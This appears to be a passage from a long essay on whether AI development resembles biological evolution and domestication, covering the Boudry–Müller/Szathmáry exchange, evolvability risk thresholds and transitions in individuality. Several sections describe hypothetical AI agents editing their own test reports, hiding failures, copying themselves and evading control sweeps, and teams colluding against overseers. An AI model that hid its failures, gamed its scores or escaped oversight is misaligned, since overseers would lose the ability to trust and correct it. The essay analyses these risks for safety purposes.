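Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space" to describe how closely AI development resembles evolution in the wild. His 2009 book replaced the yes-or-no test of Lewontin's conditions with this space, which has several dimensions. Populations that score high on all of them are paradigm cases, able to evolve complex new structures, and the rest are more or less marginal. *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (O'Connor, 2012) lists five dimensions. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews named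 after the book, explains what happens when heredity, smoothness or dependence on an individual's own traits is low. The last column of the table below applies all five dimensions to a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| Dimension | What happens if it is low | A self-modification loop |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity | Improvements disappear faster than they accumulate | Fairly high, since a child starts as a copy of its parent, though it can lose abilities |
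| Abundance of variation | Selection has little to work on | High in the scaffold, zero in a frozen model |
| Competition to reproduce | One individual's success costs the others nothing | High, since each turn as a parent is a turn that another agent doesn't get |
| Smoothness (small changes have small effects on fitness) | The population gets stuck far from the best design | Uncertain, since one altered line can break an agent |
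| Dependence of success on an individual's own traits | Luck decides, and the population drifts | Fairly high, but noisy when tests are few |

By these measures the loop is a fairly good Darwinian population. It scores well on competition, which *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) treats as a core attribute of the paradigm cases. But a herd of cattle would also score well on most of these measures, so a high score doesn't show that nobody is setting the direction.

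Boudry and Friederich call AI development less Darwinian mostly because of other dimensions. One is horizontal transmission, in which traits pass between lineages instead of from parent to child. AI companies borrow one another's ideas, and in Weng and colleagues' program, agents from separate branches read one another's code changes. This mixes the lines of descent and weakens selection on them. Another dimension is the size of each change, since engineers can replace a whole design at once. The most important is direction by intelligent agents, who can partly foresee what a change will do and who choose which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich think this choice matters more than where the variation comes from.

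Nobody has measured where AI development falls in this space, and doing so may be impossible. O'Connor imagines one population whose fitness landscape is moderately smooth everywhere and another whose landscape is half flat and half rugged. Both could have the same average smoothness but would evolve quite differently. Godfrey-Smith accepts that such scores are rough and calls the space a heuristic device. Boudry and Friederich's argument doesn't depend on a precise score, because a breeder can tame even a thoroughly Darwinian population by rewarding tameness.

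Godfrey-Smith also describes how a population can become less Darwinian, which he calls de-Darwinizing. The cells of an animal descend from ancestors that competed freely, but whether a cell's descendants reach the next generation now depends mainly on whether it is in the reproductive tissue, not on its own qualities. The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the idea to human culture, where people have gradually replaced customs that spread without much thought with ones they design. Boudry and Friederich suggest that AI will continue this trend, since a superintelligent system would be unlikely to leave its own improvement to blind trial and error. That may be true, but an AI that plans its own successors will select for whatever it wants. It would then be a breeder too, and people would have lost control of AI reproduction even though blind evolution had not returned.

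### Competition that rewards safety

Boudry and Friederich accept that competition between companies can produce results that no company intended. But they argue that it need not favour selfish AI, because buyers, regulators and courts decide what wins in a market. Flying has become much safer while airlines have competed fiercely, since passengers care about safety and an accident can ruin an airline's reputation. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed failures in Pan Am's security and led to costly settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear energy also became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although critics had predicted that companies would cut safety to build cheap reactors quickly. Some analysts now consider nuclear safety rules excessive.

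Boudry and Friederich discuss ways in which AI differs from both industries. Regulators of nuclear reactors can focus on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas general-purpose AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways. They reply that wide use also subjects AI to many kinds of test, none of which obviously favours selfishness. AI systems are also opaque, even to the engineers who build them. But breeders worked for millennia without knowing how inheritance worked, though they sometimes got nasty surprises, as when several potato varieties turned poisonous because breeding had reactivated a dormant gene.

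The aviation example depends on accidents being public. An airline can't leave a crash out of its safety record, but an agent with access to its own test report may be able to leave out its failures. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which used software to cheat emissions tests in a regulated industry when neither buyers nor inspectors could see the harm. Competition should therefore make AI safer in the respects that customers and regulators can check, but the airlines' record gives little reason to expect the same in the respects they can't.

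Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money over many generations, they would probably evolve a drive to survive and would resist being switched off. A rogue actor might set up such a competition deliberately, or a system might escape by accident. They agree with Hendrycks on this, and conclude that humans must always control the reproduction of AI systems.

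### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in PNAS on "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The abstract, reprinted by the Living Library, describes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception in the ecosystem scenario, and suggest it could amount to a new major transition in evolution.

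Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates the two scenarios with domestication and going feral, but disputes which scenario some current systems belong to. The PNAS paper gives Tierra as an example of an ecosystem and describes methods such as the Darwin Gödel Machine as "edging closer" to one. Boudry points out that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine become parents, and that none of its agents reproduces in the wild.

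Boudry is right that the Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeder scenario by the paper's own definition. However, the two scenarios are less distinct than their labels suggest. Ray wrote the rules of Tierra, which influenced what evolved there, but he did not score the programs. In a loop where agents can alter their own scores, the overseer gives up part of the breeder's role even if no agent ever leaves the sandbox.

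Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that any imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that escape the control, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, according to the summary in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Suppose defenders repeatedly sweep a network for self-copying agents. Each sweep removes 99 percent of ordinary copies but only half of those with a trait that helps them hide, and the survivors of both kinds then multiply equally fast. If 1 copy in 10,000 has the trait at the start, its share is 0.5 percent after one sweep, 20 percent after two and 93 percent after three. The trait could not spread this way if the first sweep removed every copy, because none would be left to multiply.

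Boudry accepts this argument and thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe, and thinks well-behaved AIs will help hunt down the feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But parasites depend on living hosts, whereas the danger described in the PNAS paper is a competitor that takes resources people need. Boudry acknowledges that human hunters wiped out several species of large animals. He considers that a special case, because a uniquely intelligent species was hunting much less intelligent ones, while feral AIs would face domesticated AIs on the human side. His optimism therefore depends on the domesticated AIs being reliable and capable enough.

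### Breeding for intelligence

The PNAS paper's main objection to the domestication analogy is that AI developers select for a different kind of trait than farmers do. Farmers select for milk, wool or the size of a corn cob, none of which helps an animal or plant escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what allows humans to control other species. Developers who succeed could therefore weaken their own control over AI.

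Boudry answers that ability does not bring a desire to dominate. Developers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is a fair reply to the idea that intelligence creates new motives, but it doesn't settle the question of control, because skill at chess doesn't help a program get around its operator. The agents in a self-modification loop are selected for skill at writing and changing software, which is the skill an agent would need to alter a test or copy itself to another machine. Even without a wish to escape, a more skilled agent could do more damage if an edit gave it a harmful habit.

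The two sides also disagree about deception. The PNAS paper says that current models already show deceptive skill and hidden triggers that survive safety training. Boudry thinks that language models mostly continue the kind of story they are given, so a model in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI might say. He adds that laboratories respond to such behaviour by retraining the model, which makes deception a disadvantage. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry goes further and argues that true deception requires something whose future depends on the deceit. A gene for camouflage becomes more common if it fools predators, but a deployed language model's propagation does not depend on whether it fools its user.

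The self-modification loop supplies the feedback that Boudry says is missing, since a variant with a higher reported score has more children. His argument may hold for a chatbot that a company trains once and releases, but deception can give an agent in such a loop more children, which is the kind of benefit he requires. Whether developers notice the deception and select against it depends on how well they test.

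### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry first made his case in May in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), and later condensed it into a letter to PNAS. In the letter, he agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be very dangerous, but says the April paper overstates how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

They argue that even full control of breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI by its "phenotype", its outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replied later that month that breeders always worked this way until genetic engineering arrived. They selected dogs by appearance and behaviour, without knowing the underlying genetics.

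That precedent shows that breeding by behaviour can work, but a rare failure in a dog affects one household, whereas a developer may run millions of copies of one agent. An agent that fails disastrously at random in one task out of 10,000 would have a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 test tasks without a failure. A tester would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. In a million tasks after release, the agent would fail about 100 times. Testing is even less useful if the failure occurs only in conditions that the tests leave out, because more tests of the same kind would not reveal it.

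Müller and colleagues discuss how close the danger is by pointing to experiments in which AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instruction or authorisation. They say this ability could open the way to an ecosystem scenario, but don't claim that evolution produced it. Boudry emphasises how much selection would still have to follow. In his view, drives such as self-preservation have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection, and AI has been domesticated throughout its history.

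Copying alone does not satisfy Lewontin's conditions, as Boudry and Friederich point out about most computer viruses, which spread but don't mutate. A self-modifying agent that learned to copy itself would also generate variation, and its directed edits could change it far faster than random mutations change an animal. Boudry's estimate of thousands of generations may therefore be too high for such agents. However, a copy that survives for a few days in an experiment falls far short of a population that can pay for its own computing power and outlast attempts to remove it.

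The two sides also argued over a comparison with the COVID-19 pandemic. In the April paper, Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, which AI lacks. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them, and that they meant people already knew the routes by which new diseases reach humans and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and thinks it will be just as hard to predict which feral AIs might cause trouble.

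### Whether to wait for proof

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They go further and argue that because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, people should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

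Boudry objects that people who apply the principle weigh the risks of a new technology but ignore the harm of going without it. He blames the principle for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution in places that rejected nuclear power, and for the suspension of a COVID-19 vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. He admits that a special rule for catastrophes may be reasonable, but doubts that AI experts understand goals and motives well enough to say when that rule applies. He thinks the debate needs more people who have studied minds and evolution. That complaint doesn't fit this exchange well, since two of the three authors he is answering are evolutionary biologists.

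His objection is stronger against acting on the worst expert forecast than against the Rio wording, which asks only for cost-effective measures. He supports the most obvious such measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, so the practical disagreement is mostly about how much further to go. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want absolute central human control over all AI reproduction.

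### Thresholds for evolvability

A regulator who wanted to enforce either policy would need to recognise a system that could start to evolve on its own. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published on 10 July, propose an assessment of five properties:

- whether the system can replicate or create new instances by itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist and pass to later versions
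- whether it has a source of variation, such as rewriting or merging
- whether anything selects among the versions, including benchmarks, sales or success at evading controls
- whether it can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud services, robots or the like

Rana and Singh give the example of Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. An inspection before release would miss these changes. They therefore want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of parts such as prompts, skills and memory, and to meet fixed conditions before release. An agent must not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, its developers must be able to revoke each variant, and it must pass shutdown tests set in advance.

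A loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine already has the first four properties, and whether it has the fifth depends on where its operators run it. The assessment would therefore flag many systems that breeders still firmly control. This helps identify systems that would evolve if they escaped, but distinguishing bred systems from feral ones depends mostly on the release conditions. Although these are called "thresholds", they are mostly prohibitions and required safeguards rather than numerical limits, which makes them easier to audit than a score for how Darwinian a system is. A lineage record could also help an overseer find every descendant of a variant that had learned to hide its failures, provided the agents can't edit the record.

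### What the analogy needs

Domestication may depend less on control of reproduction than Boudry and Friederich assume. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. The history of domestication therefore doesn't show that control makes a species safe to live with. The case for controlling AI reproduction must rest instead on the ability to stop copying a system that turns out badly.

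Control also helps only if the breeder's criteria match what the breeder wants. The commercial hens that fared badly in Craig and Muir's shared cages were fully domesticated and under their breeder's control, but the breeder had measured one trait and left out another. An overseer who copies whichever agent reports the highest score could make the same mistake.

The analogy is hardest to defend when there are many breeders. The PNAS paper points out that anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights, and that later users may select for addictiveness or for evading filters even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry replies that domestication has nearly always involved many breeders, and that thousands of people with different tastes should produce many kinds of AI, just as they produced many kinds of dog. If some of them breed harmful AI, he thinks their intentions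 are to blame, as with tobacco companies that made cigarettes more addictive.

Breeders with different tastes push populations apart only in the traits on which those tastes differ. A bank, a hospital and a games studio may want very different agents, but if each judges agents by their own reports, all three will, without any bad intentions, favour agents that leave out their failures. Competition makes this worse, because a firm that pays for careful checks may lose customers to one that doesn't.

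Having many breeders also makes escape more likely. If fifty groups each had an independent 1 percent chance per year of releasing an agent that could reproduce by itself, the chance of at least one release would be about 40 percent per year. An agent released by one careless group could spread to everyone's computers, whereas an airline that neglects safety mostly endangers its own passengers. Central control would address this, but it would have to cover models whose weights people have already downloaded, and no developer can recall those.

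## The view that agents may merge into new units of selection

A self-modification loop selects agents because its programmers chose to store and copy agents, much as a farmer selects cows rather than their cells. But the unit of selection can change. In a transition in individuality, entities that reproduced separately become parts of a larger entity that reproduces as one, and selection then shapes the larger entity. Every cow, for example, descends from single cells that once lived and reproduced on their own. Some biologists think that AI could take part in such a transition, as a partner of the people who use it. Agents might also merge with one another, and an overseer who kept judging them individually would then be judging parts of the entity that selection shapes.

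### How separate organisms become one

In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution. They observed that entities able to replicate independently before a transition "can only replicate as parts of a larger unit after it" (quoted in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, 2024). Critics objected that the eight had no common theory behind them. Many biologists now reserve the term "major transition" for events that create a new population of evolutionary individuals.

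Animals and plants arose when the descendants of single cells stayed together. The eukaryotic cell, the complex cell that makes up animals, plants and fungi, arose when two different microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, joined. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, and the bacterium became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

Biologists call a union of relatives fraternal and a union of unlike partners egalitarian. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, explains that the two pose different problems. The cells in a fraternal union are nearly identical, so any daughter group will resemble its parent, and the problem is how the group comes to reproduce. In an egalitarian union, each partner can already reproduce, and the problem is how the combination passes from one generation to the next. A team of copies of one agent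 could merge fraternally. A coding agent and a testing agent from separate lineages would form an egalitarian union, as would an agent and a person.

Forming a group may be the easy part of becoming a new unit of selection. *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation* reports that two of five populations of single-celled algae kept with predators evolved simple multicellular structures within about 750 generations, while none of the populations without predators did. The evolved strains kept the trait through four more years without predators. The experiment shows that cells can quickly evolve to live in clusters, but not that the clusters had begun to compete and reproduce as wholes.

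### What holds a new unit together

Many organisms begin life as a single cell, and this bottleneck limits conflict among their cells. Suppose one in ten cells in a large parent group is a cheat. If one randomly chosen cell founds each daughter group, nine in ten daughters contain no cheats and the rest contain only cheats, so cheats can exploit only their own copies. If ten cells found each daughter, only 35 percent of daughters are free of cheats, and nearly all the others are mixed. New mutations will produce cheats as a group grows, but the next bottleneck separates them from the other cells again. *Emergence of self-reinforcing information bottlenecks in multilevel selection* (Smith, Laneuville and Guttenberg, 2015) presents a model in which a marked fall in the number of cells that found each new group signals the transition to multicellular life.

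Division of labour makes the parts of a group depend on one another, as an animal's body cells depend on its eggs or sperm to pass on their genes. Some bacteria that live in filaments divide photosynthesis and nitrogen capture between cells. A single cell can't do both at once, because photosynthesis releases oxygen, which disables the enzyme that captures nitrogen from the air. In the filaments of *Anabaena*, specialised cells capture nitrogen and exchange it for carbon products from their neighbours.

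Parts that reproduce together have a common interest. Genes on one chromosome are copied together, which makes an organism something like a coalition of replicators that mostly succeed or fail as one. The mutant mouse genes in Lewontin's example are an exception because they get into more than their share of sperm. Mitochondria usually come from only one parent, and Rainey argues that inheritance from both would make different mitochondria compete within the same offspring.

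Policing deals with members that act against the group's interests. Worker bees, for example, can lay their own eggs, which would threaten the hive if the queen did not suppress them. *Scaffolding individuality* describes a strict criterion from the philosopher Ellen Clarke, under which groups that vary, reproduce and inherit traits count as individuals only if they also have internal mechanisms that police their members and mark the group off from its surroundings.

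Policing is rarely perfect, partly because selection among large units is imprecise. As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection when a fitness difference is smaller than one divided by the number of competing units. With only 20 teams, that threshold is 5 percent, so selection between teams would do little to remove a habit that left a team with 2 percent fewer daughter teams, and the habit could keep spreading within teams.

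### Cancer as the return of selection among cells

When a mutation lets a cell keep dividing despite signals to stop, selection among cells starts again inside the body. The mutant's descendants outnumber their neighbours and may kill the animal, which normally ends the tumour's lineage too. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) discusses a few cancers, found in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, that outlive their hosts because their cells pass from one animal to another. These cancers descend from an animal's own tissue but have persisted as separate evolving populations that are no longer part of any animal.

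Weak boundaries make cheating easier. *Somatic deficiency causes reproductive parasitism in a fungus* examines a fungus whose threads often fuse, so that nuclei can move through the joined network. Cheating nuclei can end up in more than their share of the reproductive cells while the organism as a whole does worse. Similarly, a cheating member of a team of agents would spend the shared computing budget on copies of itself. If teams also read one another's code, this behavior could spread to other teams before the original team failed.

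### An experiment in which cheats became seeds

The best-known laboratory attempt to start a transition used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the mat-forming bacterium in which Barnett and colleagues later evolved a genetic switch. Its "smooth" mutants, which make no cellulose, are cheats because they use the oxygen at the surface without helping to hold the mat together. As they multiply, the mat collapses. But a smooth cell can also leave a mat, and its descendants can mutate back and build another. *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the cheats could therefore serve as a means of dispersal.

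Each generation took nine days:

1. One mat-forming type founded a mat in a glass vial.
2. After six days the mat had to be intact and to have produced smooth cells. The researchers moved only the smooth cells to a new vial.
3. After three more days the smooth cells had to have produced mat-formers again, and one colony of the commonest type founded the next generation.

In a first trial, 120 lines went through this cycle, and the researchers did not replace the ones that failed. All were extinct by the sixth generation, mostly because they had not produced enough smooth cells in time. The researchers then arranged 120 lines in 15 populations of eight and replaced each dead line with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from its own population. About five of the eight lines needed replacing in each generation, but after ten generations every population still had living lines. The comparison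 treatment was the same except that after six days the researchers moved mat-forming cells and left the smooth cells behind, which purged the cheats.

Lines that reproduced through cheats became better at leaving new mats than their ancestors, while the number of cells in each mat fell. They also produced the type needed for the next phase earlier and more reliably. In the comparison treatment, the lines' success and the number of cells both rose, so better cell growth could explain all of the improvement. Because these lines did not need cheats to reproduce, they evolved to produce the smooth cheating cells more slowly.

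The fittest line had evolved a switch in which gaining or losing DNA letters turned cellulose production on and off, much like the one Barnett and colleagues later found. The line's switch depended on a mutation that damaged DNA repair, which caused frequent errors in a run of seven identical letters. When Hammerschmidt and colleagues restored the repair gene, the line changed phases more slowly and less reliably.

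Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, took that line through ten more generations, alongside a version with the repair gene restored. Lines with the switch died out less often than lines without it. In wider vials, where mats collapse more easily, the lines without it nearly disappeared, and all the survivors descended from a single vial in the second generation. In that treatment a new switch evolved through damage to a different repair gene. A switch had now evolved twice, which is good evidence that selection among lines favoured it, although the experimenters had built the life cycle that made it useful.

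### Whether group fitness can separate from cell fitness

Hammerschmidt and colleagues interpreted the falling cell numbers as a sign that the fitness of groups had "decoupled" from that of cells, as theorists had predicted for a transition. Three of the four researchers later helped to show that the two cannot literally decouple. In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) point out that the experiment measured the two fitnesses over different events, counting new mats over a whole life cycle but cells only at the end of the mat's growth.

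Their proof is short. Let *c*ᵢ(*t*) be the number of groups of size class *i* at time *t*, and let each contain *k*ᵢ cells. The total number of cells is then

n(t) = Σᵢ kᵢcᵢ(t)

Once the mix of group sizes has settled, the number of groups of each size grows by the same factor λ per step. The total *n* is a weighted sum of these numbers, so it also grows by a factor of λ. Cells and groups therefore have the same long-run growth rate.

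Suppose that a mat in one lineage contains 1,000 cells and leaves one new mat per cycle, while a mat in a rival lineage contains 800 cells and leaves 1.2 on average. Each lineage starts with ten mats. The first stays at 10,000 cells, and the second goes from 8,000 to 9,600 to 11,520. The rival's cells are more numerous after two cycles, although they would seem less fit to anyone who counted only the cells in a single mat.

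The proof assumes that group sizes stabilize and that all cells in the population are alike. It doesn't cover cheats, so a mutant can still gain within a mat while ruining it. But the proof does rule out describing a transition as a transfer of fitness from cells to groups.

Bourrat and colleagues prefer to look at traits. Early in a transition, cells often face a tradeoff, such as between growing fast and building a group that lasts. Selection on groups shifts cells along this tradeoff, which can look like decoupling. Later, a rare mutation may let the group do well at both, in a way that a cell living alone could not. They propose that breaking the tradeoff in this way is a better marker of a transition. The nitrogen-capturing filaments are one of their examples. Most of the evolved *Pseudomonas* lines persisted better but produced fewer cells, while two seem to have gained persistence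 without that loss. Two lines are weak evidence for a general marker. Single organisms also escape tradeoffs at times, so using the marker requires showing that living in a group made the escape possible.

### Ecological scaffolding

Natural selection can improve group reproduction only if groups already reproduce, so it is hard to explain how group reproduction began. Rainey's answer is ecological scaffolding, in which the environment makes groups vary, multiply and pass on their traits before the groups can do so on their own. He imagines a pond with scattered reeds, where a microbial mat surrounds each reed and the gaps between reeds keep the mats separate. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells drifting from another mat settle on the empty reed and start a new mat like the one they came from. Mats that last longer leave more daughter mats, even though the cells have no ability to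 form an organism.

In *Individuality Through Ecology* (2020), Andrew Black, Pierrick Bourrat and Rainey model the same idea. Cells grow in separate patches of food, die when the food runs out, and disperse to new patches from time to time. Fast growers outcompete slow growers within a patch, but they may use up the food too early and have few cells left to disperse. Selection between patches can therefore favour slower growth, without foresight or agreement among the cells.

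Rainey also reports an experiment with two strains of bacteria, one red and one green, growing together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, the researchers chose 30 wells and started two new wells from each, using about 100 cells per new well. When they chose wells at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an equal mix, which looked yellow, mixed communities survived. The two strains could not keep the balance themselves, so the inheritance of yellowness came entirely from the researchers' procedure.

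A scaffold matters most if its effects last after it is removed. In simulations that Rainey cites, strains evolved interactions that corrected an uneven mix of strains as a community grew, and communities kept inheriting the mix after the simulated experimenter stopped selecting for it. Bourrat and colleagues discuss another way for groups to become permanent, a ratchet in which cells accumulate mutations that help them in a group but would harm them alone. This makes returning to single life harder, even where single cells would do better. Researchers who study digital organisms also provide scaffolds, such as the system in *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System* (2021), which gave self-copying programs an easy way to mark out groups of kin.

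### Rainey's unions of humans and AI

Rainey thinks that a union between people and AI would be easy to scaffold. A law could, for example, require everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs to a new device for each child. The device would adapt to its owner and influence the owner's health, choice of partner and number of children. Pairs of people and devices would then vary and reproduce, and children would inherit the combination. From the start, the device could not reproduce without a person, and Rainey expects selection to make people dependent on the device too. He thinks people are far less likely to merge into something like a beehive, because individuals would gain too much by defecting.

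He calls the human–AI transition "imminently realizable". That may be true of the law, but it is unlikely to be true of its evolutionary effects. If one kind of pairing left 10 percent more children than its rivals, it would need about 48 generations, or 1,200 years at 25 years per generation, to grow from 1 percent of the population to half. The inheritance would also have to survive commercial updates. A supplier that installed the same new model on everyone's device would erase much of the variation between families.

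In his 2026 paper, Rainey distinguishes three routes by which humans and AI could come to evolve together:

- AI systems persist and receive updates but don't reproduce. They change which people have more children, as any lasting technology might, but the pairing of human and AI has no offspring, so no new individual forms.
- AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves, then enter partnerships with people like those between species. The partners may keep conflicting interests and would need ways to police or leave one another.
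- Children inherit AI from their parents as part of their upbringing, as in the example of the copied device.

Rainey calls the last route the clearest case of an "autogenic" transition, in which a lineage produces a new component and then absorbs it into its own reproduction. He warns that people may not notice such a transition because the component looks like a tool.

Businesses could follow a similar path much faster. They compete but rarely produce offspring that resemble them. If a portable AI system held a firm's routines and knowledge and made its decisions, someone could copy the system to a new site, where it would recruit staff and run a similar firm. Competition would then favour the systems that produced the most successful copies, and the firms would keep employees who complied with the systems. Franchises already copy routines in this way. But their employees can leave, and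 can have children whatever happens to the firm, so selection among firms would change the AI systems and working practices long before it changed people.

Rainey also doubts that people would control a merged unit. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus, and he thinks humans could end up in a similar position. Despite its name, an egalitarian transition need not leave the partners equal. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, which presents an earlier paper by Rainey and Michael Hochberg, acknowledges that the idea is still speculative.

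### Whether evolvable AI would be a major transition

In an abstract reprinted by The Living Library, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest more broadly that evolvable AI could bring a shift in "the units and substrates of evolution", a possible "Life 2.0". In the press summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which such AI "will replace or at least dominate humans".

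Whether this would be a major transition depends on the definition. Changes in how life stores and transmits information were important in the 1995 account, and evolvable AI would qualify on that basis because its heredity would run through code and weights, and it could pass on traits acquired by learning or design. Under the narrower definition, something that used to reproduce separately must become part of a larger individual. An AI population that displaced people would not meet this condition, because one population would have outcompeted another without either forming a new kind of individual. The same was true when grey squirrels replaced red ones in parts of Britain.

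The narrower definition would apply if AI agents merged with each other, or with people as Rainey imagines. Neither the breeder scenario nor the ecosystem scenario guarantees such a merger, since agents could evolve in the wild for a long time as competitors, like the programs in Tierra. The warning about domination may still be right, but it depends on the argument that AI will escape control and win, and the history of cells and organisms adds little support to that argument.

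### Signs of a new unit in a team of agents

An overseer could check whether agents have merged by testing what each can do without the others. Weng and colleagues' loop would not count as a merger on most of these tests, because it pools the experience of two agents but scores and copies each one separately.

| Sign | How an overseer could test for it |
|---|---|
| The team is copied as a whole | Check whether the archive's entries are teams, and whether daughter teams resemble their parents more than they resemble other teams |
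| Each new team has a narrow starting point | Count how many separately evolved agents contribute code to it |
| Members cannot reproduce alone | Put one member in a separate archive and see whether it can produce working successors |
| The team suppresses defectors | Insert a member that takes shared resources without working, and see whether its share of the team grows |
| The team escapes a tradeoff that limits single agents | Compare it with one agent that has the same total computing budget |

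No single sign is enough to show that a team has become a unit of selection. Teams can divide labour briefly without becoming one. No agent in a current loop can reproduce without the overseer's program, so a test of whether a member can reproduce alone has to give it all the program's usual help and withhold only its teammates. Rana and Singh propose assessing whether a system can create new instances of itself. For a team, this has to be assessed separately for the whole and for each member.

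Family trees can offer indirect evidence of selection at more than one level. In *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection*, Moreno, Hasanzadeh Fard and colleagues (2025) searched for mutations that arise more often than chance predicts but leave small, short-lived groups of descendants. That pattern suggests a trait that helps its carriers at first but later harms a larger unit. An edit that hides an agent's failures would leave the same pattern if it repeatedly spread for a short time and then held its lineage back. In simulated epidemics among 200,000 people, the method detected harm to the virus's spread between hosts in all five trials with twofold effects, but in only two of ten with effects of 10 or 30 percent. With 1.2 million people, it always detected the 30 percent effects but never the 10 percent effects. An archive of 55 agents is much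 too small for this method. The method also detects conflict between levels, which a completed merger would have largely suppressed.

Passing every test in the table would not show that a team had a goal of its own, because selection could favour the team's behaviour as a whole while each member pursued something different. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, makes a related point about Rainey and Hochberg's proposal, and asks what a human–AI pairing would need, beyond being an evolutionary individual, to be a cognitive individual too.

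### The overseer's rules as a scaffold

An overseer could unintentionally start a merger among agents. Suppose a program stores and scores only whole teams, builds each daughter team from the code of a single agent, never moves members between teams, and replaces each failed team with a copy of a surviving one. Under these rules, which do for agents what the vials and transfers did for bacteria, a team would reproduce as a unit even if its members had no tendency to cooperate.

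The members could lose the ability to work alone because nothing tests it. If one agent checks the code for errors, its teammates can drop their own checks without harming the team's performance, which may save computing time. Suppose each generation's edits remove the ability to work alone from a tenth of the members that still have it, and never restore it. After seven generations, more than half of the members would have lost it. If the overseer then went back to copying agents individually, many would fail.

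Such a team has the main advantage of a team of copies, which is that its members gain nothing by sabotaging one another. Its members also have the same incentive to collude if the team's score depends on its own test reports. The team's policing could then work against the overseer, because selection between teams could favour teams that overrule or exclude members who report failures honestly.

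The overseer would also find such a team harder to correct, because removing the member that edits the reports might disable the rest. One safeguard is to keep scoring and copying outside the team's control. Another is to breed from some members separately at regular intervals, so that agents that can't work alone leave fewer descendants. Separate breeding would keep members individually replaceable, but it would also let cheats reproduce without their team.

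## Whether the level of selection is a fact or a choice of description

The views so far all treat the level of selection as something to discover about a population, but many biologists and philosophers doubt that there is a single answer. Some think that levels are partly different ways of dividing up the same change in a population, much as an accountant can sort the same spending by month or by department. Others think that people who argue about levels are often asking different questions. This matters for AI agents because the records of a self-modification loop can appear to show selection between teams even if being in a team doesn't affect any agent.

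### One change divided in two ways

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) says that the Price equation has largely resolved the debate between kin selection and group selection by showing that they describe the same thing. Both approaches start from the covariance between trait and fitness across the whole population. The group selection approach divides this covariance into a part between groups and a part within them, while the kin selection approach divides it into the effect of an individual's trait on its own fitness and the effect of its social partners' traits.

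In the example of the two teams of cooperators and cheats, an agent that switches from cheating to cooperating gives up one offspring but raises its team's share of cooperators by a tenth. That increase gives each of the ten members, including the agent, half an offspring, so the agent's net cost is 0.5 and its nine teammates gain 4.5 in total. Its relatedness to them is 0.29, lower than the earlier figure of 0.36 because that figure counted the agent as part of its own team. This satisfies Hamilton's rule, since 0.29 × 4.5 = 1.3, which is more than the cost of 0.5. The cooperators' share rises by 0.067, the same as in the Price split.

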